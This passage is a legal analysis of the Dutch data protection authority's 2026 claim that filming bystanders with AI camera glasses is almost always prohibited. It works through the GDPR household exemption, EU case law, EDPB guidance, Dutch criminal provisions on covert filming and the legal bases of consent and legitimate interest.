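# The Dutch data protection authority's case that filming people in public with AI camera glasses is almost always prohibited

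## What the authority said and the law it applied

AI camera glasses look like ordinary eyewear but have a camera, a microphone and a connected AI assistant. On 22 September 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published a warning under the headline that filming others with camera glasses is "vrijwel altijd verboden" (almost always prohibited). It repeated the phrase on 19 November in one sentence of a press release whose main message was that consumers should not buy the glasses. Both statements are based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on handling personal data, which the Dutch call the AVG.

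Read literally, the headline means that recording a busy café terrace while walking past is illegal in nearly every case, even if nobody else ever sees the clip. But the text under it, as the Dutch press reported it, is mostly about what people do with the images afterwards. *AP says sharing images from Meta glasses is not allowed* (Quell, 2026), published on the English-language site DutchNews.nl, quotes it as stating that people may not "simply share, publish, or use for other purposes" photos and videos that show others recognisably. The article also reports that the AP regards sharing as a breach of the GDPR unless everyone in the image has given permission. Katja Mur, a member of the AP's board, did not separate filming from sharing when she commented that people should be able to walk down the street without fearing that someone films them unnoticed and then puts the images online.

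The AP also allowed for exceptions. According to Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026), which carries the report of the Dutch news agency ANP, exceptions sometimes apply to personal use, but the privacy rules apply once the wearer shares the images or makes them public. *Kan regelgeving het stiekem opnemen met camerabrillen voorkomen?*, an article on Netkwesties, a Dutch site about internet policy, paraphrases the AP most fully. It describes an exception that "can" apply to "strictly" personal or household use and that ends when the images become public.

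The AP's headline differs substantially from the body of its text. In the headline, the AP prohibits nearly all filming of other people, but in the body it prohibits nearly all sharing of the footage and does not prohibit some of the filming itself.

Reports applied the phrase "almost always prohibited" to different acts. EenVandaag's *Wat als je 'stiekem' gefilmd blijkt door een camerabril?* (2026) applied it to sharing footage and quoted a privacy lawyer, Vonne Laan, who said that filming for personal use is allowed within certain rules. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) applied it to violating bystanders' privacy, which is close to a truism. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, applied it to filming and gave household use as the possible exception. *Toezichthouder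 laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), from the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, quoted the September release as saying that filming others is almost always prohibited, and did not mention that exception.

The accounts even differ on when the exception ends. In the ANP report, it ends when the wearer shares the images or makes them public. In Netkwesties, only publication ends it, and in *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses*, either publication or wide sharing does. A wearer who sends a clip to one friend would be covered by the privacy rules under the first version, but possibly not under the other two.

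The November release does not settle the matter, because the AP gave no new reasoning in it. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), a local news site's version that closely follows the AP's text, has one sentence on the point, which repeats the AP's earlier warning that filming bystanders is almost always prohibited and links to the September page.

The headline can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it is shorthand for filming people and sharing the images. Mur's comment fits this reading, as does the word "simply" in the sentence Quell quotes, which leaves room for conditions that an outright prohibition would not. On the broad reading, the AP means that filming itself is nearly always unlawful, because the exception for personal use is so narrow that few wearers qualify. The word "strictly" supports this reading. The November sentence also supports it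 slightly, because the AP again wrote "filming" rather than "sharing" after two months in which much of the coverage had been about sharing. Which reading is legally correct depends more on the GDPR than on the AP's wording.

### The authority and the glasses

The GDPR requires every EU country to have an independent authority that supervises the handling of personal data, and in the Netherlands that is the AP. It explains the rules to the public, handles complaints, and can order someone to stop processing data or impose a fine. It also sits on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities agree on common positions. The trade magazine Security Management describes how the AP deals with a badly aimed security camera. After a passer-by complains, the AP first questions the owner, and it can act in several ways if the camera breaks the rules. A warning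 to the general public is a much milder measure that explains how the regulator interprets the law and does not bind any court. Neither the September nor the November statement is a decision against a particular wearer.

Hart van Nederland calls the AP the government's supervisor for artificial intelligence as well as privacy. The AP's directorate for coordinating algorithm supervision publishes a periodic survey of AI risks, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024) was the third edition. The study behind the November release came out as a "RAN special", evidently a special issue of that series. This probably explains why the AP spent most of the November release on whether the products are safe and reliable, and little on the legality of filming, which had been the subject in September.

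*Smart glasses*, by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), describes glasses with built-in cameras that look like ordinary glasses, prescription glasses or sunglasses and may also have a microphone, speakers and Bluetooth. A wearer can take photos or record video with sound. The recording stays in the frame's memory until the wearer imports it to a phone, and from there it can be sent to friends or posted on social media. Some models can also stream live. The wearer can ask an AI assistant about whatever is in view, for instance to translate a sign or identify a building. The glasses and their app then send an image to an AI service that usually runs on someone else's servers. The CNPD lists navigation, live translation, support for people with impaired sight or hearing, and guidance for technicians doing repairs as useful applications. On most models, a small recording light on the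 frame is the only sign to others that the camera is on. Sales figures conflict. EenVandaag reports that Meta alone has sold more than seven million pairs worldwide, while Netkwesties puts the total for all makers at about five million.

### One passer-by in one clip

Suppose a woman wearing AI camera glasses records a street musician for twenty seconds on a shopping street. A man crosses the frame on his way into a pharmacy, and his face is in focus for two seconds. She does not know him and has no interest in him.

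Those two seconds of footage are personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The man is identifiable if someone could single him out by means that people are reasonably likely to use, even if the wearer doesn't know his name. A colleague who saw the clip would recognise him, and a stranger could identify him with face-search software. If the microphone picks up his voice, that can be personal data too. If he had been a blur at the far end of the street, the clip would probably have contained no personal data about him.

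Under the GDPR, "processing" means nearly anything one can do with personal data, including collection, recording, storage, use, disclosure by transmission and erasure. Filming the man is therefore processing, whatever the woman later does with the clip. Keeping the clip on her phone and uploading it are also processing. So is a live stream that nobody saves, because the glasses collect and transmit his image. Looking at him with her own eyes does not count, because the GDPR applies to processing by automated means, which includes digital cameras, and to structured files.

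If the GDPR applies to her at all, she is also the controller, the person who decides why and how the data is processed and who is responsible for complying with the law. A controller can be a private individual as well as a company. The vendor (the maker of the glasses, or the provider of the app or AI service) may be a controller for what it does with images that reach it, but that question is complicated.

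Under Article 6 of the GDPR, processing personal data is lawful "only if" at least one of six grounds applies: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override. Processing is therefore prohibited unless the controller has one of these legal bases. "Almost always prohibited" amounts to a prediction that people wearing the glasses will almost never have one.

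Information about health, religion and political opinions has extra protection under Article 9. A clip of a man walking into a pharmacy reveals little about his health, but one of him in an oncology waiting room might reveal a lot. Netkwesties reports that in September the AP named hospitals, courts, religious buildings and political party meetings as places where people especially must be able to trust that nobody is filming or analysing them unnoticed.

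### Why a public street makes no difference

The GDPR has no rule that people accept being filmed by going out in public, though many assume it does. Its definition of personal data depends on whether someone is identifiable, and a face is as identifiable on a pavement as in a living room. The regulation excludes certain activities, such as policing, which has its own EU law, and purely personal or household activity, but it does not exclude public places. Location matters later, when one weighs a legitimate interest against the bystander's rights, because that weighing includes what people can reasonably expect. Being filmed also differs in practice from being seen. The man outside the pharmacy expects strangers to glance at him and forget him, but a recording lasts, and others can copy it, search it and show it to people who were never there.

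The AP has applied the same reasoning to other cameras. When companies put cameras in advertising columns, it told the industry that they would "almost always" need the consent of passers-by. According to Security Management, the AP said that European privacy law applies as soon as people are recognisable, and a spokeswoman said that cameras which only count people by their outlines need no consent. In the 2023–24 session, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that according to the AP a camera on a private home may film only the owner's property, not the pavement or parking spaces in front of it.

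These precedents support the claim that the GDPR applies in public places, but they are weaker support for the claim about glasses. An advertising company can't argue that its recording is a private activity, and a camera on a house records the same stretch of pavement all day, whereas a wearer films for a few seconds and moves on.

*Smart glasses*, by Sweden's data protection authority (IMY), tells the public that filming with the glasses is like filming with a mobile phone and that the same rules apply. That seems legally right, since the GDPR doesn't distinguish between devices. But Netkwesties remarks that people constantly photograph strangers with their phones for social media, often secretly, and that this is usually permitted, although the Dutch right to one's portrait can prevent it. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the AP's headline. If filming strangers with glasses is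 almost always prohibited and the same rules apply to phones, then much ordinary phone filming is prohibited too. To avoid that conclusion, one would have to show that something about the glasses changes how the rules apply. The most likely differences are that bystanders cannot tell when the camera is on and that images may go straight to an AI service.

### The argument in steps

The AP's reasoning, as reported, comes in pieces: a valid legal basis is necessary, people must know what happens to their data, the light is not enough, and household use can be an exception. To get from there to the headline one has to put the pieces in order and fill in what is missing. The result looks like this:

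1. Footage in which a bystander is recognisable is personal data, and making it is processing.
2. The household exemption, the GDPR's exclusion of purely personal or household activity, does not apply to the filming.
3. The wearer has no legal basis for it.
4. The wearer does not properly inform the bystanders.
5. So the filming is unlawful.

The first premise is the AP's own. It is also the least controversial, since it follows almost directly from the GDPR's definitions.

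The AP stated only part of the second premise. It said that the exemption stops applying once the images are public or, in some accounts, once the wearer shares them. For a clip that stays on the wearer's phone, it said only that an exception can apply. The broad reading of the headline also requires that the exemption usually fails for unshared clips, and support for that has to come from the law and the courts.

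On the third, the AP said that a wearer needs a legal basis. None of the press accounts reports it saying that no basis is available, and Quell's version, which makes an exception for permission, implies that consent could be one. Hamburg's data protection authority goes further. In a passage that Netkwesties quotes, it concludes that recognisable images of people outside one's closest family and friends are generally inadmissible, because wearers cannot obtain informed consent in practice and legitimate interests will only rarely justify the filming. The AP may well agree with this reasoning.

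The AP came close to stating the fourth. It said that people must be told what happens to their data and that the recording light is not enough. A wearer who relies on the light alone therefore does not meet the requirement. The claim that nearly all wearers do this is an assumption, though a plausible one.

The third premise, on legal basis, and the fourth, on informing people, are partly independent. A wearer who informs people still breaks Article 6 if she has no legal basis, and having one does not exempt her from the information rules. Those rules are easier to satisfy, at least in principle, because she can tell people before she starts filming. They therefore set a condition on filming, and "prohibited" is a strong word for that. So the headline, as it stands, depends mainly on the third premise.

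The third and fourth matter only if the second is true. If the household exemption covers the woman's clip of the musician, the GDPR does not apply to her filming, so it does not require her to have a legal basis or to inform the man outside the pharmacy. The exemption is especially important because the headline claim is that such filming is almost always prohibited. Plenty of wearers presumably film their holidays and their children, catch strangers in the background, and never post any of it. If keeping such clips private is enough to bring them within the exemption, the headline is wrong about a large share of filming, however strong the rest of the argument is.

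## When private filming falls outside the GDPR

Under the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply to processing "by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A natural person is a human being as opposed to an organisation, so a shop that gives its staff AI camera glasses can't use the exemption. The most important word is "purely", because an activity that is only partly private does not qualify.

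Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, create no rules of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 18 of the GDPR describes exempt activity as having "no connection to a professional or commercial activity". Its examples are correspondence, the holding of addresses, and "social networking and online activity undertaken within the context of such activities". It adds that the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for private processing, so the vendor keeps its own duties even when the wearer is exempt.

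The recital does not mention cameras, but its examples show that the exemption can cover information about people who never agreed to its use. An address book contains other people's details, and private letters often contain news about third parties. So the woman who films the street musician does not lose the exemption merely because the man outside the pharmacy is a stranger to her.

### Three private individuals before the Court of Justice

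The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. It decided the main cases under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that worded the exemption the same way.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), a woman who taught catechism in a Swedish parish built web pages at home for parishioners preparing for confirmation. The pages described her and 18 colleagues, including some of their hobbies and phone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. She took the pages down when she heard that some colleagues objected, but prosecutors still charged her. Despite her good intentions and small readership, the Court held that the exemption did not apply. It covers only activities in the course of private or family life, and publishing on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can see the data, is clearly not one of them.

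František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after unknown people had broken its windows several times. The camera recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, without sound or a live view. The system overwrote old footage when the disk was full, and only he had direct access. After someone broke another window, he gave the recording to the police, who identified two suspects. One of them challenged the camera's legality. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court held that video surveillance which covers a public space "even partially" is directed outwards from the person's private setting, and so is not purely personal. It added that protecting one's property and family could still count as a legitimate interest.

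In *Buivids* (2019), a man filmed Latvian police officers in their station while they took his statement, then posted the video on YouTube to expose what he considered unlawful conduct. The exemption did not apply because he had not restricted access to the video, so an indefinite number of people could watch it. The Court left it to the Latvian court to decide whether he could rely on the separate rules for journalism. Because the Court considered the recording and the publication together, it is unclear from the judgment whether he would have been exempt if he had kept the video private.

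These rulings contain two tests, one about the audience and one about the place. The Court stated both in a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on the people they visited door to door. It wrote that an activity is not purely personal if its purpose is to make data accessible to an unrestricted number of people, or if it extends even partially to a public space and is directed outwards from the private setting. In *Ryneš* the second test was about video surveillance, but here the Court applied it to any "activity". A wearer who posts a clip publicly clearly fails the audience test, but it is much less clear whether a wearer who merely films in the street fails the place test.

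### The EDPB's examples

The Dutch government was waiting for guidance from the European authorities. In August 2026 two members of parliament, Zwinkels and Straatman, asked which Dutch rules apply when wearers film recognisable people (*Vragen van de leden Zwinkels en Straatman*, 2026). The state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen, replied on 24 September (*Antwoord op vragen van de leden Zwinkels en Straatman over camerabrillen*, 2026). Netkwesties quotes the reply as saying it is sensible to wait for the EDPB's findings before starting an investigation.

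According to the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the GDPR does not apply to a wearer whose actions are purely personal and outside any professional or commercial context. Examples include sharing a photo or video "with a family member or a friend only" and using the glasses for personal translation in a private context. The EDPB says authorities must interpret this exemption narrowly and case by case. It does not cover sharing with an indefinite number of people on a public social media account, or official, professional, political or other non-personal use. In those situations the wearer is a controller, alone or jointly with someone else, and must comply with the whole GDPR.

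The EDPB's press release from the same day describes the first example differently. Its exempt wearer "shares a photo or records a video of family members or friends", so the friends appear in the video, whereas in the statement they receive it. This difference matters to the man outside the pharmacy. If the woman sends the clip to her brother, she fits the statement's example, whoever is in the picture. She does not fit the press release's video example, because she recorded strangers. The statement carries more weight because it is the text the board adopted, but the board calls it a set of preliminary reflections, and it would not bind a court.

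Neither text has an example of someone who films strangers and keeps the clip.

### A clip of strangers that never leaves the phone

The *Ryneš* ruling is the best argument that the woman's clip is not exempt. Ryneš had a private motive and kept his footage to himself until someone attacked his house again, but the exemption did not apply because his camera covered a public footpath. Keeping a recording private is therefore not always enough. Only part of what he filmed was public space, whereas her glasses film nothing else. The EU adopted the GDPR sixteen months after *Ryneš* and kept the wording of the exemption, which suggests that its legislators accepted the ruling.

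The Hamburg data protection authority seems to take this view. According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), the authority gave its conclusion about people outside the wearer's closest circle in a report of 10 September. It presumably assumed that the exemption rarely covers footage of strangers.

The counterargument is that *Ryneš* was about surveillance. His camera filmed the same stretch of path and front door for months, and he had installed it to identify people later. The neighbours opposite could not avoid it. Someone who records twenty seconds of music on a shopping street isn't monitoring anybody, and the people who cross the frame are incidental. The Court limited its answer to a camera system that an individual installs on his home to protect property, health and life. If the place test applied literally to every camera, a tourist who photographed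 a busy square would have to find a legal basis for each recognisable face and inform each person, even if the photo never left an album. It is hard to believe that the legislators intended this when they exempted much private social networking.

The authorities' own guidance supports this side. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices, which the October statement cites for its example about family and friends, exempt a tourist who records his holiday with a phone and a camcorder and shows the footage only to friends and family. They also exempt a mountain biker who films her descent with an action camera for her own entertainment, even if she captures some personal data, though their example places her in a remote area. In *Do I have to comply with privacy laws* (2022), the AP similarly told the public that the GDPR in principle does not apply to private recordings for domestic use. It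 does apply to people who film public space "for security purposes" or make the images available to an unlimited number of people, neither of which the woman with the musician's clip does.

The second view seems stronger for ordinary clips, because the tourist example is close to her case and comes from the board on which the AP sits. But the Court of Justice could still prefer the literal version of the place test, which it repeated in 2018. The exemption also becomes less plausible the more the filming resembles surveillance, for instance if a wearer follows one person around, or records every walk and searches the footage afterwards.

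A wearer can also lose the exemption because of their purpose in filming, even if nobody else has seen the footage. Reed Smith's *IT & Data Protection Update Germany 1/2026* (2026) describes an Austrian ruling of October 2025 about a husband who secretly opened his wife's email account and photographed her diary for their divorce. The court held that the exemption does not apply to data intended for use in court proceedings. By the same reasoning, a wearer who films a neighbour to build a case against him is not exempt. Such filming may be fairly common, since a sociologist's study that the EDPB commissioned found that people sometimes use the glasses to watch one another and to handle evidence.

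The exemption may also cover a man who secretly films women on a beach for his own gratification and shows nobody the footage, because his purpose is personal in the ordinary sense of the word. Since he covertly targets particular people, he is arguably closer to Ryneš than to the tourist, but the exemption's wording does not mention secrecy. If he is exempt, only another law could prohibit what he does.

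If private clips like the woman's are exempt, the AP's "almost always prohibited" can be right only about footage that wearers publish, share widely or use for non-private ends. If such clips are not exempt, the claim could still be right, but only if wearers also lack a legal basis. The Dutch government applies the GDPR to home cameras and requires a legal basis for them. In its answer to the Tweede Kamer, mentioned in the previous section, it explained that owners may deliberately point a camera at public space only in exceptional cases, and must then rely on one of the GDPR's six grounds. For wearers, the obvious ground to rely on is legitimate interest.

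### One clip, five uses

Suppose the woman filmed the musician because she liked the song, and consider five things she might do with the clip.

She keeps the clip on her phone. She is probably exempt, for the reasons above, and if so she owes the man outside the pharmacy nothing under the GDPR. Her exemption is less certain if the app passes the clip to the vendor. The lawyer Vonne Laan told EenVandaag that people who film for personal use may not share recognisable images of others with, for example, the manufacturer. The EDPB appears more lenient towards the wearer. It exempts private translation with the glasses, which often depends on an online service, and holds the vendor responsible for its own processing.

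She sends the clip to her mother, which matches the EDPB's example almost exactly, so she is exempt. According to Dagblad010, the AP took a stricter position in its September warning, that the privacy rules apply as soon as the wearer shares the images. The EDPB's position is the better guide because it is more recent and explicitly addresses sharing with one person. She would not be exempt if her mother ran a news site and wanted the clip for it.

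If she sends it to a large group chat, whether she is exempt depends on the group. Sharing it with twelve relatives who all know each other is still part of family life, although the EDPB's word "only" leaves room for doubt. A neighbourhood group with 300 members, which anyone can join through a link, is close to an indefinite audience, so she is probably not exempt. Using a formally closed group should not help her much. NPO Radio 1's *Moet de 'gluurbril' verboden worden?* (2026) discussed a report in *De Telegraaf* that men had used smart glasses to secretly film hundreds of women on beaches, in supermarkets and at erotic parties, and that the footage circulated on a large scale in a closed Telegram group. It would be absurd to call that a household activity because the group was closed.

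If she posts the clip on a public account, she is not exempt. This is the clearest of the five cases, because *Lindqvist*, *Buivids* and the EDPB all give the same answer. The test is who can see the clip, so the number of people who actually watch it does not matter. If she filmed intending to post, the filming was not purely personal either. If she decided to post only later, the GDPR applies at least from the moment she made that decision.

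If she livestreams on a public channel, she is not exempt, for the same reason, even if nobody saves the stream. Livestreaming is arguably worse than posting, because she films and publishes at once and cannot first cut or blur the two seconds with the man's face. A video call to her mother through the glasses has one recipient, so she should be exempt, just as when she sends her mother the clip.

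### Whether the GDPR reaches private people at all

Netkwesties' *We zijn zelf de grootste privacyschenders* objects to the whole approach. It argues that the GDPR barely regulates how people violate each other's privacy, although people themselves are the biggest risk to it. Its main example is doorbell cameras, about 1.6 million of which are in use in the Netherlands. They often record the public road, although they are not allowed to. It adds that the AP has not yet intervened.

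Much of this criticism is sound. The exemption takes the relationships in which people most often film each other outside the GDPR, and the information duties make more sense for a company than for someone on a walk. But Lindqvist, Ryneš and Buivids were all private individuals, and the Court applied data protection law to each of them. The doorbell example supports a complaint about missing enforcement, which differs from the one Netkwesties makes, because under *Ryneš* the GDPR does apply to a doorbell that films the street. The AP has more or less admitted this problem. According to Security Management's *AP wil preventieve aanpak deurbelcamera's*, it considers checking every doorbell unrealistic and therefore also relies on prevention. Checking every pair of glasses would be harder still, since they move around and look like ordinary eyewear.

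Dutch law also has older rules against covert filming, which have no household exemption. When parliament was extending the offence, the justice minister told the Eerste Kamer (2002), the upper house, that people should not be able to spy on one another with hidden cameras unchecked and unpunished. He called this partly a matter of decency.

### What still binds an exempt wearer

Two articles of the Dutch Criminal Code deal with covert filming. Article 441b applies to places open to the public, including the street, and Article 139f applies to homes and other places not open to the public. Both have had their present scope since 2004. The government explained them in the memorandum that accompanied the bill (Tweede Kamer, *Memorie van toelichting*, 2001) and in its written answers to MPs (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2001).

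Article 441b makes it an offence to unlawfully make an image of a person in a place open to the public, using a technical device that someone has "aangebracht" (installed or fitted) for that purpose and whose presence is not clearly disclosed. The image need not be stored, so a livestream can qualify. The article is hard to apply to glasses because "aangebracht" was meant to refer to a more or less permanent installation, such as a camera on a shop wall. The memorandum explicitly excludes a tourist who films the street with a video camera and catches pedestrians who don't immediately notice, because he operates the camera openly and by hand.

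The government did not require a permanent installation, though. A camera hidden in a suitcase counts, and the government accepted in its answers to the Tweede Kamer that even a hand-held camera counts once someone takes an extra step that conceals it, such as hiding it in an object.

One can argue from this that AI camera glasses qualify, because the camera is inside an everyday object and nobody operates it openly by hand. The counterargument is that the extra step must be aimed at covert filming, and an ordinary wearer takes no such step because the manufacturer built the camera into the frame and added a recording light. A court could accept either argument. A wearer who tapes over or disables the light has a much weaker case, because that is an extra step with an obvious purpose.

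Under the memorandum's separate standard for clear disclosure, people on the spot must be able to find out fairly easily whether someone is using a camera. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) reports that the light on those glasses is often too dim to notice, which counts against the wearer. The Hamburg authority has suggested that smart glasses could be illegal in Germany as recording equipment disguised as an everyday object, and Zwinkels and Straatman asked what that approach could mean for Dutch rules.

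The offence also requires intent to film a person. The man outside the pharmacy came into the frame by accident, so filming him is very probably not an offence under Article 441b. The woman did mean to film the musician, so whether that was an offence would depend on the meaning of the disputed words and on whether a judge considers it unlawful to film a street performer in this way.

Article 139f fits glasses more easily, because it does not require the device to be "aangebracht". It applies to anyone who intentionally and unlawfully makes an image of a person in a home or another non-public place with a device whose presence is not clear. The memorandum to the Tweede Kamer includes gardens and enclosed yards, and treats a changing cubicle as non-public while someone is using it, even though the shop is open to everyone. The same reasoning should cover a toilet cubicle. Householders who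 secretly film their guests also commit an offence in principle. So a wearer who covertly records a dinner party and keeps the video may be exempt from the GDPR and still break the criminal law.

Sound recording is covered separately by Articles 139a and 139b, which prohibit secretly recording conversations. Article 139a applies in homes and other enclosed premises, and Article 139b applies elsewhere, including in public. Neither article prohibits participants from recording their own conversations. The articles could apply to someone who uses the glasses to pick up what two strangers are saying at the next table, but someone whose microphone happens to catch background talk would normally lack the necessary intent.

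Prosecutors have rarely used the filming offences, at least in the past. From 1996 until September 2001 they handled 15 cases under Article 139f and none under Article 441b, which then covered only shops, restaurants and similar places. The government told the Tweede Kamer that it did not expect the extension to increase these numbers significantly.

Portrait rights under the Dutch Copyright Act concern publication. Article 21 prohibits publishing a portrait that the person shown did not commission if that person has a reasonable interest in preventing publication. Privacy is such an interest, and courts weigh it against freedom of expression. A recognisable figure in a video can be a portrait. Article 21 therefore does not protect the man outside the pharmacy against a clip that stays on the woman's phone, and it adds to his protection mainly where the GDPR already applies.

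A passer-by who finds out about a private clip and wants it deleted has few options. In EenVandaag, Laan advised people to ask the person who filmed them to delete the video, to send the manufacturer a removal request and, if that fails, to go to the AP or a court. But the AP has no power under the GDPR over a wearer who is exempt from it. The passer-by would have to go to a civil court and argue that filming him, or keeping the clip, was an unlawful act that violated his privacy. That would be difficult to argue over two seconds of video from a shopping street.

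## Which legal basis a wearer could rely on

A wearer who posts a clip on a public account falls outside the household exemption, so she needs one of the six grounds in Article 6 for every recognisable person in it. Four of the six hardly ever fit a private person filming on a shopping street. A contract helps only if the person filmed is a party to it, so it could cover an actor she has hired but not the people walking past. A legal obligation must come from legislation, and no law obliges anyone to film the street with glasses. A public task also needs a basis in legislation. Flight (2026) points out in *Cameras cameras en nog meer cameras*, a lecture on camera rules, that even a government body can't just declare something to be in the public interest, because another law has to give it the task. Someone's vital interests could justify filming an unconscious man so that a doctor on a video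 call can see him, but such cases are rare.

That leaves consent and legitimate interest, the two grounds that Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, also gives as examples.

### Asking a crowd for consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what someone wants, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. A wearer in a crowd would find each of these requirements hard to meet.

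People give consent freely only if they can refuse without a disadvantage, and on a busy street the only way to refuse is often to turn round. Consent must also be specific to a particular purpose, so someone who agrees to appear in a clip has not thereby agreed to appear on a public channel. To be informed, people must at least know who is filming them and why. According to recital 32, silence and inactivity do not count as consent, so someone who sees the recording light and walks past has not consented. People must also be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, which is hard if they don't know who the wearer is. The wearer must be able to prove that the people filmed consented.

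Timing is an even bigger problem, because consent has to come before the processing, and a moving camera has already captured the man's face by the time the wearer can speak to him. If she asks people afterwards and deletes the footage of those who refuse, she limits the harm, but she has still recorded them without their consent.

The AP has suggested a way to get consent for cameras in advertising screens. According to Security Management, the AP told the industry that an operator could ask people through an app or a QR code and then film only those who agree. This is at least conceivable for a screen, because it stays in one place and people can choose to walk up to it, whereas someone wearing camera glasses moves towards people who have made no such choice.

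Consent can work for an interview. Suppose the woman waits until the musician has finished, tells him that she runs a channel about street music, and asks if she can film a few questions and post them. He says yes on camera, which gives her the proof she needs, and she tells him the name of her account so that he can find her. She should also tell him if the footage will go to an AI service. His consent is valid, but it doesn't cover the people walking behind him, whom she has to keep out of the frame, blur or film on another legal basis. If he withdraws his consent a month later, she has to take the video down, although the withdrawal doesn't make the earlier publication unlawful.

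The CNPD describes a looser idea of consent under Luxembourg's separate rules on people's right to their own image. Case law there distinguishes targeted pictures, in which someone is the main subject, from pictures of a general scene. Targeted pictures require consent, but posing may be enough to imply it. For general scenes, informing people is usually enough. Those rules can't be carried over to Article 6. Waving at the camera might be a clear affirmative action consenting to being filmed, but it hardly shows agreement to publication.

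### What legitimate interest requires

For people the wearer has not spoken to, only legitimate interest remains. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or someone else, "except where such interests are overridden by" the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned, especially if that person is a child. Courts divide this into three requirements, all of which the controller must meet. *Advisering aan de VNG inzake de gewenste beperking van het gebruik* (2025) gives a detailed Dutch explanation. It is a report on smart doorbells that the law firm Pels Rijcken and the consultancy Highberg wrote for the association of Dutch municipalities.

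The interest must be lawful, concrete and current. A purely speculative problem isn't enough, though an imminent danger can be. In practice, courts and authorities accept an interest fairly readily, so this requirement does little to stop people with cameras.

The necessity test is stricter, because the controller must check whether a less intrusive method would work about as well and must record no more than the purpose requires. A homeowner who fears burglars should first consider better locks, lighting or a fence.

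The controller must then weigh the interests involved before filming. The outcome depends on how many people the camera captures, where they are, what the footage reveals and whether they could expect to be filmed. That expectation is judged by what a reasonable outsider would expect in the situation, not by how the person filmed feels. Opinion research is therefore of limited use. In a French survey quoted in a leaflet on smart glasses by UODO, Poland's data protection authority, 67% of respondents saw the glasses as a threat to privacy, but this doesn't establish what people should expect on a given street. Pels Rijcken and Highberg also note that the mere presence of a warning sign does not mean that passers-by ought to expect a camera.

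According to the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices, people may expect not to be filmed in places where they relax or meet, such as park benches, restaurant tables, cinemas and gyms, and their interests will often prevail there over those of the person filming. A café terrace is therefore one of the worst places to rely on legitimate interest, even though it is public. The EDPB's October statement adds medical facilities, schools, swimming pools and beaches to the places where using the glasses is especially sensitive.

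Pels Rijcken and Highberg write that the interest of the controller, here the wearer, must outweigh the other person's. The GDPR is slightly less strict, because legitimate interest fails as a legal basis only if the other person's interests override the wearer's. If the two are evenly balanced, the wearer should be able to rely on it.

### A cyclist with evidence and a creator with an audience

A man who cycles to work every day has nearly been hit twice at the same junction. He starts recording the journey with AI camera glasses so that he can prove what happened if a driver hits him. Because he is collecting evidence, he probably can't rely on the household exemption.

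His interest is legitimate. The Court of Justice accepted protecting oneself and one's property as a legitimate interest in *Ryneš*, and in a 2017 Latvian case it accepted identifying someone who has damaged your property in order to sue them. The danger is also more than speculative, given the two near misses.

The wearer may fail the necessity test. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines conclude that a driver who installs a dashcam to have evidence of an accident should not constantly record the traffic and the people near the road, because the chance of an accident is too theoretical to justify it. Germany's highest civil court took much the same view in 2018, under the law before the GDPR. It considered permanent recording unlawful because a dashcam can instead overwrite its footage at short intervals and save only the moments around a collision. It nevertheless let the driver use the recording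 as evidence.

So the cyclist has a good case if his camera keeps only the last minute or so, saves a clip when something happens and does not record conversations. If the glasses can't do this, he has to record the whole journey to capture one incident, and he stores footage of other commuters every day. A helmet camera that overwrites its footage would then be less intrusive and easier to see. The AP's camera policy in the Staatscourant (2016), the Dutch government gazette, already covered moving cameras in a chapter on drones, dashcams and other smart cameras.

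If he does record an offence, he also has to consider Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of data about criminal offences. The Dutch implementing act lets people process such data to protect their interests when the offence is committed against them, so he should be able to give the clip to the police or his insurer. This exception probably doesn't cover posting the driver's face online as a punishment, because he doesn't need to do that to prove his claim.

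A creator who uses the glasses to provoke strangers and posts their reactions has a weak position under the GDPR. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, describes people who do this systematically to build an audience, and whose subjects sometimes discover weeks later that they are in a video. It adds that those subjects often find they can do little about it legally. That may be true in practice, even though the GDPR applies in Ireland too.

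The prankster has an interest in earning money and expressing himself, and neither is unlawful. He can also argue that he has to film secretly, since nobody reacts naturally to a prank they know about. But he could still ask permission before posting, as hidden-camera television programmes can, and blur the people who refuse or whom he can't find. The balance of interests is even more clearly against him, because his subjects didn't expect a camera, he has chosen the moments that embarrass them, and they can't get the video back once others have copied it. According to Pels Rijcken en Highberg, it matters in human rights cases about private life whether someone publishes footage in a way that goes beyond what people could normally foresee. A person who answers a stranger's odd question at a bus stop can foresee that the people waiting there will hear the answer, but not that thousands of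 others will.

A less aggressive creator has a better claim to legitimate interest. Someone who posts a video of a long walk through Utrecht, where people pass through the frame but none is the subject, affects each of them much less. Still, because software can blur faces, he would have to explain why his video needs to show them. His claim is arguable, but he would be unwise to rely on it for a shot that lingers on a terrace or a playground.

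### The clip that nobody else sees

If the place test from *Ryneš* applies literally, the woman who keeps her clip of the street musician on her phone also needs a legal basis, and she may well have one.

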